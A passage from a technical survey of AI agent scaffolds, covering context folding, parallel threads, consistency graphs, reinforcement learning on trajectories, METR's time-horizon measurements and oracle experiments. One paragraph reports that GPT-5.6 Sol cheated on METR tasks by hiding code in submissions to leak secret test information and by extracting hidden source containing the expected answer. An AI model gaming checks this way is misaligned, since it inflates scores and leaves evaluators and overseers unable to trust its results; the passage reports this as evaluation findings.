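On one research question, four branches reduced a record of 107,000 tokens to 6,000. Folding suits searches, where the agent may read ten pages to find one fact. However, the message may leave out something that turns out to matter, such as a second candidate on one of those pages.

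Sun and colleagues tested the method on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. All the agents used the same model, Seed-OSS-36B. The folding and summary agents had a 32,000-token context window, which they could clear and refill up to ten times.

| Agent | Window (tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 32,000 | 28.6 | 43.6 |
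| ReAct | 327,000 | 47.8 | 55.2 |
| Summary | 32,000 | 38.6 | 48.8 |
| Folding | 32,000 | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| ReAct, trained | 327,000 | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| Summary, trained | 32,000 | 52.7 | 55.0 |
| Folding, trained the same way | 32,000 | 56.7 | 56.4 |
| Folding, trained to fold well | 32,000 | 62.0 | 58.0 |

Without training, folding did better than summaries and much better than ReAct with the same small context window. But ReAct with a large window did better still, so an agent with room for the whole record may be better off keeping it. After the same reinforcement learning, folding and large-window ReAct were about equal.

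Folding outperformed trained ReAct only after training that also penalised behaviours such as doing long searches in the main context or drifting away from the subtask in a branch. Its lead was then three problems out of 500 on SWE-bench and 12 questions out of 150 on BrowseComp-Plus, and even the larger lead could be partly chance. It is clearer that the folding agent did at least as well as ReAct with a context window one tenth the size.

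### Separate threads

In FoldAgent, the main task has to wait until the current branch returns. *Self-Manager* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lets the main agent start several threads that run at the same time. Each thread is an ordinary ReAct loop with its own context. It receives a description of its subtask and whatever part of the main context the main agent passes on. At every step, the main agent gets a list of the threads with their tasks, status and results, and it can stop any that are no longer useful.

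Xu and colleagues measured how much information the methods lose by having a language model list the useful facts in the context before and after each summary, fold or new thread. The score is a judge's rating of research reports on 100 topics, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the agent in every case.

| Method | Facts lost per change (%) | Changes per task | Report score | BrowseComp-Plus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
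| ReAct | – | – | 40.5 | 28.5 |
| ReSum (summaries) | 25.2 | 2.7 | 42.8 | 31.2 |
| FoldAgent | 19.2 | 5.6 | 41.8 | 35.7 |
| Self-Manager | 11.5 | 7.0 | 44.3 | 36.2 |

Loss per change makes methods that change the context often look better than they are, because losses accumulate. If every fact ran the same risk at each change, 46% of the earliest facts would survive all of ReSum's changes, 42% would survive Self-Manager's and 30% would survive FoldAgent's. Folding and threads probably do better, since they leave most of the main context alone, but the published rates aren't enough to confirm this.

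Self-Manager had the best report score of the four methods, although its citations were accurate less often than ReSum's. On BrowseComp-Plus, it led FoldAgent by only half a point. It also cost 9 cents per task, compared with FoldAgent's 5, and took slightly longer because it made more tool calls. ReAct's context peaked at only about 13,000 tokens on average in a 128,000-token window, so the gains must have come from dividing the work or keeping distractions out, not from preventing the window from filling up.

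### Keeping the full record outside the context

The Adaptive Consistency Graph keeps everything but shows the agent only a part of it. The scaffold splits each observation into small pieces and stores them outside the context, together with the action that produced them. It links pieces that are similar or come from the same source. Before each decision, it works like this:

1. It searches the record twice, once for pieces related to the task and once for pieces related to the latest step, and combines the best matches.
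2. It adds pieces linked to these matches.
3. It arranges the evidence under the exact words of the user's requirements, using the agent's own statements about which requirement each action was for.
4. It puts as much of the result as fits into a view of at most 5,000 tokens, which the agent reads alongside its recent steps.

For the hotel search, the view could show the words "accepts dogs" next to the pet policies the agent has found. The scaffold can leave out a piece of evidence now and bring it back later, which a summary doesn't allow. The links show where evidence came from, but not whether it is true or whether the agent has met the requirement.

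Wang and colleagues compared the method with ReAct and four other systems on BrowseComp-Plus, on shopping and travel plans from DeepPlanning, and on SWE-bench Lite, another set of software problems:

| Model and method | DeepPlanning (%) | BrowseComp-Plus (%) | SWE-bench Lite (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ReAct | 10.8 | 62.4 | 60.3 | 44.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, consistency graph | 12.4 | 73.5 | 64.7 | 50.2 |
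| DeepSeek V4 Flash, ReAct | 6.4 | 68.2 | 56.7 | 43.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, consistency graph | 11.7 | 62.7 | 63.3 | 45.9 |

The largest gain and the only loss were both on BrowseComp-Plus, so the effect depends on the model as well as the task. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the gains on the other two benchmarks were small enough to be due to chance, and the method used about twice as many model calls as ReAct on SWE-bench Lite.

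Plain ReAct did better on average than all four other systems, including one that compresses the history and one that has a separate component manage the context. The best of these four averaged 23% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 28% with DeepSeek. The comparison shows that managing the context can do more harm than leaving it alone, though not that compression always hurts. Some of the four systems' scores were close to zero, which suggests that the systems were a poor fit for these models or tasks.

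On SWE-bench Lite with DeepSeek, 26% of ReAct's failed runs ended without a proposed fix, compared with 1% for the agent with the consistency graph. Both agents rarely repeated themselves, and at about the same rate. The graph seems to have helped the agent get as far as proposing a fix, but in nearly all of its failed runs the fix was wrong.

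## How far do agents built on this loop get today?

Agents in late 2026 still reason, call a tool, read the result and repeat. Their models learned this loop in training, so they no longer need examples to copy. The best agents succeed about half the time on self-contained software tasks that would take a skilled person a full working week. At OpenAI, agents complete slightly less than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Comparisons that keep the model fixed show that a more elaborate scaffold can improve results a lot, have no effect or make them worse.

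### What remains of ReAct

In 2022, the scaffold had to find the action in the model's text and cut the model off before it made up an observation. A current model writes each tool call as structured data, with a named tool and named inputs, and then stops until the result arrives. The second step of the question about Milhouse's name could look like this in the two formats:

| Part of the step | ReAct prompt, 2022 | Structured call, 2026 |
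|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | A line of text after the label "Thought 2", imitating six exemplars | Text in a separate reasoning channel, with no exemplars |
| Request | `Lookup[named after]` | `{"name": "lookup", "input": {"text": "named after"}}` |
| Result | The scaffold pastes the sentence after the label "Observation 2" | The scaffold returns the sentence in a separate field, with the identifier of the call |
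| End of the task | `Finish[Richard Nixon]` | An answer without a tool call |

Field names differ between providers. When the model makes several calls at once, the scaffold needs the identifier to show which result belongs to which call.

Structured calls prevent formatting failures like GPT-4o's in ALFWorld, but they don't prevent well-formed calls with the wrong content. An agent can still look up the wrong phrase, or the same phrase five times.

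The loop has changed less than its format. *LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) defines a ReAct agent almost as Yao and colleagues did in 2022, except that it treats a thought and a tool call together as one action. In June, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on what it calls its "ReAct agent harness". "ReAct" here means the plain loop, without the hand-written examples in the original prompt.

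### How models learn the loop

Developers teach models to use tools partly through reinforcement learning on whole trajectories. A typical round works like this:

1. The agent attempts the same task several times, writing its own reasoning and tool calls.
2. A checker scores each attempt, for example by running software tests on the result.
3. The training algorithm makes the model's text in the better attempts more probable and its text in the worse ones less probable. It leaves out the observations, because the tools wrote those.

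In a common version, the weight of an attempt is its reward minus the average reward for that task. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Training therefore needs tasks that the agent completes on some attempts and fails on others.

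Training makes a thought more probable if it tends to come before success, so nobody has to write down what a good thought looks like. But every token in a successful attempt gets the same credit, including those in pointless searches, so it takes many attempts to separate useful habits from accidents. Long trajectories make this harder because a single score has to cover hundreds of decisions.

Rakhsha and colleagues chose the Qwen3 models partly because their reinforcement learning had already included tasks with many turns. The researchers still put example trajectories in the prompt, and the models did worse when the examples' format didn't match the environment's feedback. The researchers had switched off the models' built-in thinking mode, which made the set-up more like that of 2022.

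Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) names coding and mathematics as fields where it has driven progress. It is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research.

A checker that examines only the result can also reward an attempt that exploits a flaw in the test. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model that METR had run on its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR believes the wording of the scaffold's prompts can affect how often this happens, so training may not be the only cause.

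### How METR measures task length

METR measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, attempt each task as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.
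2. The agent makes six independent attempts at each task, within a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers look for cheating and correct the scores.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the length of the task.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of the task length, which makes it equivalent to

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where t is the length of the task, H is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls. H is the 50% time horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

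H_80 = H / 4^(1/β)

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's time horizons for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would complete 89% of ten-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may still consistently succeed or fail at many of them. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with the mixed third. The tasks it always fails require a different method or a better model.

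The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can run. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people, mainly because they take fewer actions. They can often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

METR counts work as one long task only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task repeated a thousand times. Debugging a complex system is closer to a real long task, because each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The horizon therefore mostly measures chains of dependent steps with some backtracking, and is weak evidence of how well agents handle points with many possible next steps.

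### The newest estimates

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20, 2026. The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

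| Model | 50% horizon | Uncertainty, where METR gives a figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | upper bound 2.3 times the estimate |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | – |

The horizon figures for the two Claude models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, a METR researcher, had predicted in January that the best model would reach a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought that forecast was much too conservative.

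If GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell with task length as gradually as GPT-5's, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about 7 hours. This is an extrapolation, and the slope of the curve may have changed between the two models. On this estimate, an agent that completes a week's work unaided half the time may need supervision on anything longer than a working day if its user can accept only one failure in five.

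### How certain are the horizons?

Long tasks are expensive to time, so METR has few of them. The suite METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks. Only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. METR (2026) noted in March that no task was longer than 30 hours, and the choice of tasks alone often made the measurements uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. In May, METR warned that the suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November suite covers longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of its human times are estimates. "About a working week" is therefore a rough figure.

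The human times are uncertain even when people have attempted the tasks. METR averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who worked for hours and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor shifts the horizons without changing their growth rate. The growth rate would change if the people METR used for the harder tasks were more skilled, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

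Doubling the time a task takes people may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) replaced METR's straight-line relation with a flexible curve, using results from 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

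METR's 80% horizons may also be too long. Tasks of equal length vary greatly in difficulty, and *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's figures describe a task of typical difficulty. For a user who wants an 80% success rate across all tasks of a certain length, the horizon is shorter, because hard tasks lower it more than easy ones raise it. The post estimates that the 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten. Its estimate of the doubling time, 4.3 months with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1, is close to METR's, so the evidence for rapid growth is much firmer than the evidence for any single horizon.

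### From test suites to real work

METR's original tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic check, whereas real work often depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) stated that the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A second OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), followed in November and measured how coding agents affect AI research.

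EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated shares of research tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March (%) | October (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 | 46 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 | 35 |

The September statement is compatible with these numbers because an agent can complete some tasks of several days while failing many shorter ones.

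Success roughly doubled or tripled in seven months. METR's formula turns the October results into a horizon. Placing the two groups at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, gives

H ≈ 2.2 hours and H_80 ≈ 16 minutes

The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, so the horizon doubled about every five months. Each curve passes through only two points, and the 16-minute figure lies far outside the measured range. By October, researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the progress.

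*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar argument from data published by OpenAI and Google. Faisal gives 80% horizons of an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours. Naam concludes that benchmark results greatly overstate what agents can do in practice.

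Part of this gap arises because the two kinds of data count tasks differently. In OpenAI's data, a task does not count if a person steps in, even if the agent would have finished after one clarifying answer. Naam himself raises the objection that some real assignments may also be impossible as stated. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would need to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On GPT-5's curve, success reaches 94% for tasks one thirtieth as long as the 50% horizon, and 80% for tasks about one fifth as long. Impossible tasks could therefore shorten the 80% horizon about sixfold while hardly affecting the agent's usefulness on the rest. Naam also had to estimate the METR horizons from scores on a general index of AI capabilities, because METR had not measured every model directly.

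The kind of work can matter more than its length. OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. That 54-percentage-point difference is about five times the October difference between the two task lengths.

Other tests on real work have had similar results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

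METR has added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. On the design task, Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar", a year after every model had been clearly below it. There are still too few of these tasks to measure how fast judgement is improving. METR (2026) used only five tasks to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, including a competition to train a small language model quickly and the rating of conceptual arguments.

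A long time horizon on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do work with no clear test of success. In a ReAct loop, a failed software test gives the agent an error message to respond to, but a poor research idea may produce none, so the agent can follow it for many steps before anything looks wrong.

### How much does the scaffold add?

METR's published horizons describe a model together with a scaffold. Before measuring a model, METR tries it on a small set of development tasks and picks a suitable scaffold, which may be ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code or Codex. A rise from one model to the next could therefore be partly due to a change of scaffold. When METR moved to its larger suite in January, it also changed the software that runs the evaluations, but attributed only a relatively small share of the change in results to the new software.

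Comparisons that keep the model fixed are more informative, and several experiments in earlier sections used models from 2026. In Lyu and colleagues' robot tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 37 of 75 attempts with the benchmark's own scaffold and in 34 with Claude Code. Using Claude Code made no detectable difference, although it is specialised for coding and isn't usually used to control robot arms.

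GPT-5.6 Luna's completion rate on the AppWorld tasks was 22 percentage points lower with a plan written in advance than with ReAct, but 18 points higher with TaReD, which gave it better access to tools. Wang and colleagues compared ReAct with five ways of managing the context, and only the consistency graph did better than ReAct on average. The dependency graph tested at SAP did no better than parallel ReAct.

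The helpful scaffolds gave the model something it lacked, such as a tool or a piece of evidence it could no longer find. Scaffolds that made a strong model work in a set order often worsened its performance.

METR's formula gives a sense of how large such gains are. If a new scaffold changes the success rate at some length from p to q, it multiplies the horizon by

((q / (1 − q)) / (p / (1 − p)))^(1/β)

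With GPT-5's slope, a rise from 50% to 55% lengthens the horizon by 28%. At one doubling every 3.6 months, new models bring the same improvement in five or six weeks. A gain as large as TaReD's would make the horizon about 2.5 times as long, which would take new models nearly five months. This conversion is rough because AppWorld isn't part of METR's suite and its slope may differ. Still, it suggests that a typical gain from a scaffold is small next to a year of progress in models, though a scaffold that supplies missing tools may be well worth building.

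### Is planning, state tracking or execution the bottleneck?

Rakhsha and colleagues looked for the skills that hold agents back by supplying each skill perfectly and measuring how much the agent improved. They call each kind of help an oracle:

- The planning oracle states the next subtask on an optimal path, so the agent doesn't have to think beyond the current turn.
- The state oracle describes the current situation exactly, such as the agent's position on a grid.
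- The pruning oracle deletes the earlier history. It works only together with the state oracle, since the agent would otherwise lose track of the task.

Planning and state tracking can each be on or off, which gives four combinations, and pruning adds two more. The main experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters in three small games. These models are far weaker than the best agents of late 2026, so their success rates don't measure the limits of current agents. The experiment is useful because a real scaffold offers imperfect versions of the same help through a planner, notes and a shorter context.

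In ListWorld, the agent has to turn one list into another by removing elements from left to right. Suppose the list is [4, 7, 1, 9, 3] and the target is [4, 1, 3]. The agent first removes the 7, which is at position 1 counting from zero. The list is now [4, 1, 9, 3], so the 9 has moved from position 3 to position 2. An agent that still uses position 3 removes the 3, which the target needs, and no later action can put it back.

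In TreeWorld, the agent searches a tree for a value by requesting the children of one node at a time, and it has to remember which branches it hasn't explored. In GridWorld, it walks to a goal while avoiding holes that use up its budget. Both games allow some detours.

Success fell sharply in all three games as the tasks grew longer, even though most individual steps were still right. In some settings the agent chose an optimal action more than 60% of the time but almost never completed the task. The gap between step accuracy and task success was largest in ListWorld, where the agent cannot recover from a mistake.

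The most useful kind of help depended on the game:

| Game | What helped most | What helped little or did harm |
|---|---|---|
| ListWorld | Pruning the history | Planning brought Gemma 3, another model family, little benefit |
| TreeWorld | State tracking | – |
| GridWorld | Planning | State tracking had little effect, and pruning did harm |

The pattern makes sense given what each game demands. In ListWorld, the agent can easily tell which elements to remove, and even with a hint to remove the 9, it would still have to work out where the 9 is now. In TreeWorld, the agent has to return to unexplored branches, so an exact record is valuable. In GridWorld, the agent knows the map from the start and needs a route, and Rakhsha and colleagues suggest it also benefits from remembering where it came from.

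Larger models did better everywhere, which left less room for the oracles to help. To compare sizes fairly, the researchers gave larger models longer tasks, so that every model succeeded about 30% of the time in ListWorld and TreeWorld and about 75% in GridWorld. Planning then helped models of all sizes about equally, while state tracking tended to help larger models more. Pruning helped models with 4 and 8 billion parameters but harmed those with 14 and 32 billion. GPT-4o, which is larger still, also began to do worse with pruning in ListWorld, where every Qwen3 and Gemma 3 model benefited.

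No single skill was the bottleneck in all three games, but all three required the agent to carry out nearly every step correctly, which became harder as the games got longer. However, the oracles don't separate the skills completely. The planning oracle uses the current state to choose the best next subtask, so it also does some of the agent's state tracking. The agent also has to read and follow the oracle's text, and failing to do so looks the same as an execution failure.

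The pruning results may explain why several context-managing systems did worse than plain ReAct with newer models. Removing distractions helps a small model, but a larger one may be able to ignore them and use details the scaffold would have deleted. The larger Qwen3 models did worse with pruning even though the state oracle in these games guaranteed that every necessary fact was kept.
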